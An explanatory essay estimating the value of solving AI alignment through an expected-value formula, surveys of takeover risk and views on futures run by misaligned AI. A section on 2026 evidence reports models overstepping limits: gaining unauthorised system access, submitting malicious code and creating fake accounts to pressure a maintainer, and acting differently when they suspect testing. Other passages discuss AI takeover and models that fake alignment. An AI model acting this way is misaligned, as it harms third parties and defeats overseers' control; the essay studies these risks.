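# How much would solving AI alignment improve the long-run future?

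## What exactly is being estimated?

AI alignment is the problem of building AI systems that act as the people responsible for them intend. The problem matters most for systems that do not exist yet. Many researchers expect AI to outperform people at nearly everything, including the work that keeps people in control of governments, armies and economies. If systems that capable had aims that conflicted with their developers' aims, they might take that control for themselves. A misaligned takeover is an outcome in which AI systems acting against their developers' intentions gain lasting control over most power and resources.

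Several researchers have tried to estimate how much solving AI alignment would improve the long-run future. Their estimates are hard to compare, partly because the researchers disagree about the facts and partly because they are not all estimating the same thing.

### Two senses of "alignment"

In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined alignment, which he also calls intent alignment, as an AI system trying to do what its user wants it to do. This definition doesn't require the system to be competent or the user to be wise. An AI system that ruins a harvest by misjudging the weather is aligned if it was trying to help the farmer. A system that helps a dictator hunt down dissidents is also aligned if it is trying to do what the dictator wants.

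Christiano has acknowledged that this conception is narrow. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview, he cautioned that his estimate of the risk from misalignment left out most of what people normally worry about with AI. He was counting only cases in which developers try to build a system that does what they want and end up with one that is not even trying to. This excludes wars fought with AI weapons and a coup by a small group whose AI systems obey it perfectly. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra defines alignment in the same narrow way in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*. She says perfect alignment means only that AI systems won't deliberately disregard their designers' intent, which is not enough to make AI good for the world.

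Other writers use "alignment" more broadly. In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky describes it as the study of how to develop advanced machine intelligences so that running them produces good outcomes in the real world. On that usage, the alignment problem also includes the question of what AI should aim at. On a demanding version of this usage, an AI system is aligned only if it pursues what people would ideally want after reflection.

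A solution in the broad sense is valuable almost by definition. Suppose that extremely capable AI systems shape the future and pursue what people would want if they had thought everything through. The future could still disappoint, through bad luck or because what people want on reflection is not what is actually good. But the systems would already be working to fix any large shortfall that people would mind on reflection. Asking how good the future would be if alignment were solved therefore tells us little, because all the difficulty lies in whether anyone can solve it. Under the narrow sense, the value of a solution could be high or low, depending on what people do with machines that try to do as they ask.

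People can easily switch from one sense of alignment to the other in the middle of an argument. Someone might observe that AI systems are getting better at following instructions, conclude that alignment is within reach, and add that aligned AI would bring about a superb future. The observation is about alignment in the narrow sense, but the claim about the future relies on the broad sense. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) describe and reject a common view that makes this switch easy. It holds that humanity will either fail to align AI and permanently lose power, or succeed and then use AI to solve all its other problems. The optimistic half of this view is close to a truism if alignment is meant broadly, but if it is meant narrowly, that half is a bold prediction about how people will behave.

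Some definitions fall in between. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Joe Carlsmith counts the problem as solved only if people become able to get a significant portion of the available benefits from superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. A society that avoided takeover by never switching such systems on would not meet this condition, but one that obtained the benefits and then used them badly could.

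From here on, "alignment" without a qualifier means alignment in the narrow sense, because only that sense leaves open how valuable a solution would be.

### Putting the future on a scale

Nobody knows which future will come about, so we estimate the future's expected value. This is the average of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. For example, if an outcome worth 0.8 and one worth 0.2 are the only possibilities and are equally likely, the expected value is 0.5.

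The estimate also needs a unit. The philosopher MacAskill (2025) uses a scale with two fixed points in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse and Philip Trammell. Extinction, meaning that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor replaces it, has value 0. The best feasible future, defined as the 99.99th percentile of a well-informed probability distribution over how well the future might go, has value 1. Values above 1 are possible, since one future in ten thousand could be better still. Futures worse than extinction have negative values.

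On a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1, the value of a future F between them is the probability q that makes two prospects equally good. One is F for certain, and the other is a gamble with probability q of the best feasible future and probability 1 − q of extinction. For example, a future worth 0.1 is as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

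This procedure works for any moral view whose ranking of gambles obeys four conditions set out by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern:

- *Completeness:* for any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- *Transitivity:* if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, X is better than Z.
- *Continuity:* if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
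- *Independence:* mixing the same third prospect, in the same proportion, into both sides of a comparison does not reverse it.

A ranking that meets these conditions determines a numerical scale, apart from the choice of a zero and a unit, which also differ between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Some reasonable moral views do not meet the conditions. For instance, a view on which certain outcomes cannot be compared has no complete ranking, and MacAskill and his co-authors set such views aside.

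A low number on this scale can describe a pleasant world. Someone who assigns 0.1 to a future of free, healthy, prosperous people that lasts for millions of years is committed to saying that an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with an 89% chance of extinction, would be better. Many people would find this hard to accept, which is a reason for them to assign a higher number. Moorhouse and MacAskill hold that many wonderful-sounding futures score low. They admit that this is not intuitively obvious when put in terms of such a gamble, but they defend it. They add that one can think a gamble better and still think it wrong to impose it on everyone.

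The scale's zero also needs to be chosen carefully. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, equates the value of humanity's future with what the world would lose if humanity went extinct immediately but painlessly. This is a difference between two outcomes, so it does not require a natural zero of goodness. It does require extinction to be a loss, which Greaves notes some people dispute. Extinction may not be a loss on views that give very strong priority to reducing suffering, and it is unclear whether it is one on views that creating happy people has no value in itself. If the best feasible future were no better than extinction, the scale would not work.

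### The long run, and catastrophes short of extinction

Most estimates of the value of alignment rest on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter most, or very much, in choosing what to do now. MacAskill and Trammell split an action's expected value into the part that falls before 2100 and the part that falls after. A longtermist, as they define the term, must hold that the best available action is at least close to the best for the period after 2100, and can often ignore effects before then when ranking options. Effects on people alive today then hardly change the estimate, even though those people have a great deal at stake in an AI takeover.

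Estimates that average over the far future ordinarily assume that the average exists, and it may not. Wilkinson notes in *The unexpected value of the future* that many longtermists reach their view by combining an impartial sum of everyone's good with expected value theory, a combination that fails if the future's expected value is undefined. A Cauchy distribution, for example, has no expected value. It looks like a bell curve with very thick tails, and extreme values are common enough that the average of a growing sample never settles. Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the future supports a distribution with this kind of defect, and proposes an extension of expected value theory to deal with it.

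Longtermists most want to prevent existential catastrophes, which here means events that permanently destroy most of the value the future could have had, whether or not everyone dies. Counting only extinction would be too narrow. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world, allows no prospect of escape, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but the regime had already done most of the damage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition covers this case because it includes any permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential. It is harder to apply to a regime from which there is a slight chance of escape, because nobody can yet say whether the destruction is permanent. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore propose to count any event that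 causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

A misaligned takeover would probably be such an event, but it isn't one by definition. In Greaves's example, AI systems that have no experiences themselves replace humanity and then create large numbers of beings whose lives go very well. From an impartial point of view, that need not be a catastrophe. An estimate therefore needs one number for the chance of a takeover and another for how good the future would be after one.

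### The formula

Three quantities are enough to write the estimate down. Let p be the probability of a misaligned takeover if no further alignment work is done. Let A be the expected value of the future if there is no misaligned takeover, and U its expected value after one, both on the scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. The future then has two branches, and its expected value is

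(1 − p)A + pU.

A complete solution removes the takeover branch and leaves A. The gain is the difference:

A − [(1 − p)A + pU] = p(A − U).

The value of solving alignment is the chance that the solution was needed, multiplied by how much better things go when it works. "Solved" has to mean that the people building powerful AI use the solution, because a published technique does not change p if someone deploys a misaligned system without using it.

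A is an average over everything that could happen without a takeover, including nuclear war, engineered pandemics and human dictatorship. The formula assumes that solving alignment leaves all of those risks unchanged. If a solution changed them, so that the expected value without a takeover became A′, the gain would be p(A − U) + (A′ − A), where the second term could be positive or negative.

A subtler assumption is that futures rescued from takeover are as good, on average, as those that never needed rescue. MacAskill, drawing on Trammell's argument about extinction-level catastrophes, doubts that this holds in general, because a world that needs saving is more likely to be badly coordinated or vulnerable in other ways. If p is 0.2, U is 0, and rescued futures are worth 0.05 while the others are worth 0.1, the gain is 0.01 rather than 0.02.

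The table applies the basic formula to a few sets of inputs. All of them put the chance of takeover at 20%.

| p | A | U | Expected value before | Expected value after | Gain, p(A − U) | Improvement on "before" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 25% |

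The top row follows an illustration that MacAskill describes as close to his own views, although his 20% covers every near-term catastrophe that would leave the future almost worthless, not just takeover. In this row, solving alignment raises the expected value of the future from 0.08 to 0.10, which is a 25% improvement but only 2% of what was attainable. The bottom row has the same 25% improvement with ten times the gain. Whenever U is 0, the percentage improvement depends only on p, so you can't tell from it how good the resulting future is.

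With A at 0.6 and U at 0.1, solving alignment raises the value of the future from 0.5 to 0.6. This gain is five times that of the top row, even though takeover is no more likely and the world after a takeover is better, and almost all of the difference comes from A. Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is can therefore still disagree by a factor of five about the value of a solution, because they disagree about what humans would do with the future if they kept control of it.

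The bottom row shows the all-or-nothing view, in which A is 1, U is 0, and the gain is p. People who quote their probability of AI catastrophe as if it were the value at stake are assuming these values.

Someone unsure about p and A − U cannot always estimate the gain by multiplying their averages. Suppose a person gives equal weight to two pictures of AI. In one, AI systems have alien aims, p is 0.35 and A − U is 0.6, so the gain is 0.21. In the other, they absorb much of human morality from their training, p is 0.05 and A − U is 0.2, so the gain is 0.01. The expected gain is the average of the two, 0.11. Multiplying the average p (0.2) by the average A − U (0.4) gives only 0.08. This shortcut understates the expected gain when takeover is more likely in the worlds where it would be worse.

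### What "10% worse" means

Some estimates combine all three inputs in a single figure. When Christiano told AI Impacts that the future was perhaps 10% worse because of failure to align AI, one of the interviewers asked whether he meant a change in expected value, and he said yes. In the notation above, the loss as a fraction of what the future would otherwise be worth is

p(A − U)/A = p(1 − U/A).

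If this is set to 0.1, the probability of takeover, p, still depends on how good the future would be after a takeover. If a takeover destroys everything of value, U is 0 and p is 10%. If the future after a takeover is half as good as the alternative, p is 20%. If it is as much worse than extinction as the alternative is better, so that U = −A, p is 5%. "10% worse" and "a 10% chance of doom" therefore mean the same thing only if doom is worth exactly as much as extinction.

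The figure does not determine the gain on the 0-to-1 scale either, since a tenth of A is 0.01 if A is 0.1 and 0.06 if A is 0.6. The percentage gain from undoing a loss is also larger than the percentage loss: undoing a 10% loss makes the future about 11% better. The gap widens as the risk grows. At p = 0.9 and U = 0, the future is 90% worse than it could be, and a solution makes it ten times as good.

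### The whole problem, the field and one more person

The gain discussed so far is the difference between a complete solution and a world in which alignment work stops today. Nobody can choose to bring about that whole difference. A foundation or a student choosing a career wants to know how much a particular amount of work would add, and that gain can be thousands of times smaller.

Let p(x) be the probability of takeover after x further researcher-years of alignment work, so that p(0) is the p of the formula. If the field as a whole will do x researcher-years, its work is worth [p(0) − p(x)](A − U), where the baseline is again a world with no further work. The marginal value, which is the value of one more researcher-year, is [p(x) − p(x + 1)](A − U), where the baseline is a world in which everyone else carries on as planned.

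Suppose A = 0.6, U = 0.1 and, purely for illustration, the field will lower the chance of takeover from 20% to 12%. A complete solution is worth 0.10. The field's work is worth 0.04, and a complete solution would add the remaining 0.06. An extra researcher-year is worth 0.0000005 if it lowers the chance of takeover by one in a million. These figures are consistent with each other, and an essay could call any of them "the value of alignment research".

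In the same interview, Christiano estimated these quantities separately. He guessed that a well-staffed field with a good understanding of the problem might cut the 10% loss to 5%, and that one additional person could achieve perhaps a thousandth of that five-point reduction, or one part in 20,000. He stressed that the numbers were made up. A thousandth is also the average contribution per person in a field of a thousand, and he thought a newcomer could easily manage it because so few people then worked on alignment. In a crowded field, the next person would usually add less than the average because others have already taken the most promising projects.

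A researcher who says there is a 12% chance of an AI takeover is normally predicting what will happen with the field's expected efforts already included. That number is p(x), not p(0). Multiplied by A − U, it gives the value of solving whatever the field will leave unsolved, which may be much less than the value of solving the whole problem. If researchers were nearly certain to solve alignment in time, forecasts of takeover would be close to zero, and so would the value of an extra researcher, even though the field's work as a whole might be worth more than almost anything else people did that century.

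## How much of the future's value do researchers expect misalignment to cost?

Most published numbers about AI risk are probabilities of a catastrophe, which researchers define in different ways. Christiano's 10% is one of the few direct estimates of lost value.

### Christiano's 10%

Christiano gave this figure in 2019, when AI Impacts asked him whether significant effort to reduce the risk from advanced AI was valuable. He called it "kind of a random number", but he put the loss below 50%, and thought it was above 10% if AI came soon. He expected his figure to be lower than anyone's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group known for its pessimism about alignment, and higher than almost anyone's in the world at large.

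He kept the figure low because he saw several "saving throws", a term from tabletop games for a dice roll that lets a player escape harm. Misalignment ruins the future only if all of them fail:

- There may be no serious problem, since developers will try to build AI that does what they want and may simply succeed. Christiano gave odds of two to one that a non-trivial problem exists.
- Researchers may solve the problem on paper in advance. He put the chance of this at one in three or more.
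- Developers may cope by trial and error.
- People may decline to build systems that would destroy what they value.
- A future with unaligned AI may turn out to be not that bad.

He gave numbers for only the first two saving throws. If there is a two-in-three chance that the problem is real, and a two-in-three chance that nobody solves it on paper, the chance of both is 44%. The other three saving throws would have to remove more than three quarters of that to bring the loss down to 10%, which they would do if each independently had about a 40% chance of working.

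Christiano did not think these factors were independent. A society too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to build dangerous systems anyway, so simply multiplying the probabilities understates the risk. On the other hand, partial successes such as some theoretical understanding, fairly careful trial and error, and some reluctance to deploy might be enough together even if none would be enough alone.

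He also had a reason for doubt that didn't depend on any details about AI. He argued that few problems can each remove 10% of the future's value. If a hundred problems each removed a tenth of whatever was left, the future would keep 0.9 to the power 100 of its value, or about 1 part in 37,600. (In the interview he guessed a thousandth, then something much smaller.) A future that keeps at least half of its value can have at most six such losses, because seven would leave 48%.

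This argument assumes that the future is good. The arithmetic also allows for a world that faces a hundred such problems and is worth almost nothing. Someone who expects the future to reach only a tenth of its potential, as in MacAskill's illustration, can consistently expect 21 losses of this size. A defender could reply that worlds with a hundred problems hardly matter when we decide what to do, since fixing one problem would not save them. That reply gives us a reason to act as though our world has few such problems, but no evidence that it does, so it can't lower the probability of catastrophe.

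In 2023 Christiano published a fuller set of probabilities, which *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model* presents as diagrams. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of a 15% chance of takeover by AI systems that humans build and a 7% chance of takeover by smarter AI that those systems build.

Christiano's 15% allowed for realistic efforts to prevent a takeover. He said that if nobody made any effort, his figure for AI systems built by humans would be more like 50%, though he doubted that "no effort" was a fully coherent scenario. The 50% is therefore closer to p, and the 15% is closer to the risk that remains after alignment research. The match is rough because "effort" here also includes laws and ordinary commercial caution.

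A 22% chance of takeover is compatible with a 10% loss of value if the future after a takeover is worth about 55% of what it would otherwise be. Christiano may also have become more worried between 2019 and 2023. He warned that his numbers change from day to day, and that he might say 33% one day and 66% another.

### Two surveys of AI safety researchers

Bensinger (2021), in *"Existential risk from AI" survey results*, put two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk, and 44 of them answered. He contacted people at MIRI, where he worked, and at OpenAI, DeepMind, the funder Open Philanthropy and two university institutes. Both questions asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been". They differed in the cause:

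- *Too little research:* humanity does not do enough technical AI safety research. Bensinger suggested a comparison with a world in which ten thousand top researchers work on the problem for 200 years before human-level AI arrives.
- *Unintended behaviour:* AI systems do not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

On the question about too little research, the mean answer was about 30% and the median was 20%. On the question about unintended behaviour, the mean was about 40% and the median was 30%. The individual answers that Bensinger quotes range from about 2% on both questions to 98% on the first and 96% on the second.

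Respondents' comments explain why their answers to the two questions differed. One person answered 20% for too little research and 90% for unintended behaviour, reasoning that technical research was necessary but far from sufficient. Another, who answered 26% and 66%, pointed out that the company building the AI might apply a solution badly or not at all, and that solving alignment might be impossible. The answers about unintended behaviour are therefore closer to an estimate of what a solution would be worth if everyone used it, while the answers about research are closer to an estimate of what even an enormous research effort could achieve.

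The averages also depend heavily on who replied. MIRI staff gave a mean of 80% for unintended behaviour. Without them and the respondents who named no employer, the mean was 28%. Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give a probability above 10% to a claim similar to his research question. In the survey, 11 of the 19 researchers from those organisations did.

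Nine months earlier, in August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had surveyed a similar community for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). Of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers they contacted, 75 replied. Their mean probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, was 23%, and the median was 10%.

Those numbers are lower than Bensinger's, even though they also cover war and deliberate misuse of AI. This is probably partly because MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, against 1 of 43 in the earlier survey. The format may also have mattered. Clarke and his co-authors offered a list of probabilities with fourteen options below 10% and only two above 90%, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger let people write any number, but many of them knew that he thought the risk was high.

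Clarke and colleagues also asked what kind of catastrophe was likely if one happened. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems gain control of the future. Misalignment would therefore account for roughly 5 percentage points of the median 10% risk. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

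### Forecasts from wider groups

People outside the AI safety community have mostly given lower estimates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which participants made forecasts and then spent months trying to change each other's minds. The median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions on short-term questions, and 3% among AI experts. For AI killing at least a tenth of humanity within any five-year period before 2100, the medians were 2.1% and 12%. Debate hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. Their median forecasts for AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad were 2030 or later, but it reached that standard in 2025.

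In the largest survey, Katja Grace and colleagues received 2,778 responses in late 2023 from researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The question's wording varied between respondents. Some estimated the chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Their median was 10%, even though the outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes combined. Describing how something might happen seems to make it feel more probable.

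The table collects the medians, all of which date from before 2025.

| Who answered | Year | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 safety and governance researchers (Clarke and colleagues) | 2020 | Existential catastrophe due to AI | 10% |
| 44 long-term AI risk researchers (Bensinger) | 2021 | Drastically less value, from too little safety research | 20% |
| The same 44 | 2021 | Drastically less value, from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% |
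| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction due to AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction due to AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Authors at AI conferences | 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment due to AI | 5% |
| Other authors in the same survey | 2023 | The same, because humans cannot control AI | 10% |

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, to find the beliefs behind such differences. The answers fell into two clusters. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that people can always turn off a badly behaved system. Others saw future AI as an agent that would develop its own drives, such as self-preservation. The experts who worried least also knew least about the safety literature, and 63% of the sample knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence,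 the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Field concludes that safety researchers should explain their basic concepts better. But the correlation could also exist because people who are already worried seek out that literature, and only about ten of the 111 experts were safety researchers.

Some individuals have since given much higher estimates. In September 2026, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Tom's Hardware reported in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* that the estimate covered the next ten years. That is more than 25 times the superforecasters' 2022 median, for a period about an eighth as long. But it is one person's view, and people who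 worry about AI are more likely to take such jobs.

### Extinction, takeover and lost value

One person's probabilities for these outcomes can differ widely. In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, with 11 points for takeover and 9 for other causes, such as more destructive wars. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in that period at 46%, which includes the 22 points for takeover, the 9 for other deaths and 15 for outcomes such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments.

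Christiano's estimates of 11%, 20%, 22% and 46% could each be reported as his "p(doom)", the popular term for the probability of an AI catastrophe, but only the 22% is his probability of AI takeover. Using 46% as p would more than double the estimated value of solving alignment, because that figure includes wars and dictatorships that could happen even with perfectly obedient AI. The estimate would be halved if p were 11%, which leaves out takeovers that most people survive.

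On Christiano's view, such takeovers make up a large share of the total. He put the chance that a takeover kills humans at "50 50" in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. He thought AI systems would have only weak incentives to kill people, because they could take control of resources by making humans irrelevant. Deaths would be more likely if the takeover involved a war or biological weapons, or if AI activity destroyed the ecosystems that people depend on. At 50 50 odds, a 10% chance of a takeover that kills everyone implies a 20% chance of takeover.

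"Drastically less value" is a different kind of measure because it depends on where each respondent draws the line. One of Bensinger's respondents answered 50% for unintended behaviour but said the figure would be about 15% on a narrower reading. Another was unsure whether to count a future that is far better than the present but could have been better still. If the chance of a drastic loss is 30% and nothing is lost otherwise, the expected loss is 27% of the future's value when "drastic" means losing nine tenths of it, but 15% when it means losing half.

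### What the evidence of 2026 does to p

In 2019 Christiano also told AI Impacts that he might change his mind depending on whether AI systems behaved well to win people's trust and then betrayed them, despite modest efforts to prevent this. His view might also change depending on how models behaved in situations unlike their training and how well simple oversight worked.

Anthropic has since published evidence on how models behave outside training. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic attributed the incidents to poor operational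 security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

An incident at the UK AI Security Institute is harder to excuse as confusion about what was real. In July 2026, the institute deliberately gave the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, and the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) points to hundreds of OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and calls that incident more severe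 than any of Anthropic's.

Anthropic's models used harmful means to complete a task, which is different from the patient betrayal Christiano described, in which an AI hides a plan to seize power. But the incidents weaken his first saving throw, the possibility that there is no serious problem. If he went from two-to-one odds that a problem exists to certainty, and nothing else changed, his estimate of the loss would rise from 10% to 15%. A bigger increase would require some of the other saving throws to look weaker too. Timing also raises the estimate, since he thought the loss was above 10% if AI came soon, and Benton thinks AI agents smarter than any human may arrive within a couple of years.

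Anthropic's own assessment of the risk has also risen. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk of catastrophe from misaligned behaviour by the company's deployed models as "very low, but not fully negligible". In August 2026, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) raised the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings to "low", a change that the blog ai.rud.is highlights in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

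These ratings cover existing models, whereas p also covers much more capable systems that nobody has built. A low rating is therefore reassuring about p only if the reasons for it will still hold for those systems. In October 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined those reasons in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review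 but did neither.

If the risk is low because models have limited capabilities, it will rise as they improve unless safeguards and alignment improve too. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) suggests that this could matter soon. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research.

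Some evidence, however, supports Christiano's hope that people will decline to build systems that would destroy what they value. According to Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after the incidents, and several researchers and industry leaders now want to slow AI development. Benton is less hopeful, because competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

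Nobody can yet say how much all this should change p. Cotra notes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but training may have taught the models to do well on those tests without making them aligned. If so, a misaligned model would score about as well as an aligned one, and a good score would be little reason to lower p.

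## How good or bad would a future run by misaligned AI be?

The expected value of the future after an AI takeover, U, depends on what the AI would do with the resources it controlled, which might eventually include those of many galaxies. Many longtermists set U at about zero. MacAskill describes the usual approach as avoiding "roughly zero-value futures", and he counts both extinction and misaligned takeover among them.

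### Why U might be close to zero

One argument for a low U is that value is fragile. Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that an AI could create a future worth almost nothing even if it lacked only one human value. For example, an AI with every human value except a dislike of repetition might find the best possible moment and replay it forever.

A future run by misaligned AI may also contain no conscious beings to enjoy it. *Losing the Future*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that the chess computer Deep Blue played well without feeling anything. Pain and pleasure are one way to steer behaviour, but probably not the most efficient, so a superintelligence might have no use for them. Consciousness would then be common in the distant future only if something powerful wanted it. The supplement's guess is that there is "significantly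 less than a 50 percent chance" that a superintelligence would care about consciousness, and a lower chance that it would care about happy experiences.

A chance somewhat below half is not close to zero, so the case for a very low U also needs the claim about fragility. *If Anyone Builds It* applies that claim to galaxies full of the smallest brains that can feel pleasure, all feeling as much of it as possible, and calls this a tragedy compared with a future of varied lives and people who care about one another. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters would consider it nearly ideal. If this outcome has a 20% chance, it adds almost 0.2 to U for that person, but only 0.002 for someone who values the outcome at 0.01.

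### Soares's seven classes of outcome

In 2022 Soares, who then led MIRI, put rough numbers on how well the future might go. He and Rob Bensinger sorted outcomes into seven classes, and Soares gave the odds of each in four scenarios:

- humans with superintelligent AI that pursues what they would ideally want
- humans who never build superintelligence
- a randomly chosen alien species that has aligned its own superintelligence
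- misaligned AI.

He warned that his numbers were off the cuff and that he might change them after a few more minutes' thought. For humans who never build superintelligence, his odds were 1 : 5 : 7 : 5 : 14 : 1 from strong utopia down to weak dystopia, with almost no weight on strong dystopia. The table converts these odds to percentages.

| Class of outcome | Rough meaning | Humans without superintelligence |
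|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | About as good as the future could be | 3% |
| Weak utopia | Wonderful, but clearly short of the best | 15% |
| "Pretty good" | Good, but no utopia | 21% |
| Conscious "meh" | Little value, though conscious beings exist | 15% |
| Unconscious "meh" | Little value and hardly any consciousness | 42% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 3% |
| Strong dystopia | Something actively works against all that humans value | Under 0.5% |

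This row looks bleak largely because Soares gave humans without superintelligence only a 20% chance of keeping control of their part of the universe. He gave a 50% chance that they would lose it to aliens and a 30% chance that they would lose it to misaligned AI built by aliens. That AI probably accounts for most of the 42%.

If humans build misaligned AI, Soares expected the default outcome to be "a wasteland of molecular squiggles", which falls in the unconscious "meh" class and makes U roughly zero. He thought an outcome much worse than zero was unlikely, putting the probability of strong dystopia below 0.5% in all four scenarios. He guessed that value falls by a large factor at each step from humans with aligned superintelligence, to humans without it, to a random alien species, to misaligned AI.

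Soares ranked a future run by aliens above one run by misaligned AI because evolution shaped aliens as it shaped us, which could leave them with some values we recognise. Developers train AI to be good at particular tasks, and the resulting goals are less likely to overlap with ours. He also regarded consciousness as an accident of our evolutionary history that powerful minds could do without. He imagined a time machine that takes random actions and resets the universe unless a chosen result occurs. The machine would reliably bring about complicated results, as a brilliant planner would, without thinking or feeling anything. Soares was about 90% confident that if people built hundreds of unrelated superintelligent systems, fewer than 1% would be conscious. Most of his remaining doubt was about his theory of consciousness, since conscious AI could be common if the theory is wrong.

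Soares's definitions make the gap between his best and worst scenarios wider than A − U. His scenario of humans with superintelligence assumes alignment in the broad sense, and Bensinger expected most people to agree that it would go about as well as possible. Bensinger said that he would call an AI "aligned by default" if it did exactly what people want without anyone having tried to make it. This excludes the luckiest cases from the misaligned scenario, whereas U includes them if the AI took power against its developers' intentions, however well it then behaved.

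### Small errors and missing parts

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Grace (2022) argues that Yudkowsky's boredom example involves the wrong kind of mistake. Someone writing down human values from memory might forget boredom, just as a child drawing a face might forget the nose. Machine learning rarely makes that kind of mistake. Image generators learn from huge numbers of photographs and almost never produce a face without a nose. If AI systems learn values from examples in the same way, Grace expects slight errors throughout rather than a major omission. She could not describe a slight difference in values that would be catastrophic.

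Grace adds that "human values" covers a range of values. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Rule by an AI whose values fell inside this range would be no worse in expectation than rule by other humans, and U would be about as high as A.

One weakness of the comparison with faces is that an image generator only has to produce typical faces, while a superintelligence would search for the arrangement of the universe that scores highest by its own values. Such a thorough search is likely to find outcomes where the learned values are wrong, because overrating an outcome raises its score.

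U is also an average over only the AI systems that take power, which are not a fair sample of the systems people might build. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, points out that a successful takeover is evidence about an AI's values, since it shows that humans failed to give the AI values that would have prevented the takeover. Grace accepts that training might produce a system that only pretends to share its developers' goals, and that its real goals could be almost anything. If 99 designs in 100 had nearly human values and never rebelled, they would greatly lower p without affecting U. Grace's argument is therefore a better reason to expect few takeovers than to expect good ones. Still, an AI's willingness to seize power doesn't show what it wants the power for, and many human revolutionaries have had decent aims.

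### Christiano on good successors

In 2018, Christiano asked which unaligned AIs, if any, people should be content to leave in charge. He called an AI a "good successor" if he would rather hand it the world than accept a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, a future run by a good successor must be worth at least 90% as much as a future with aligned AI.

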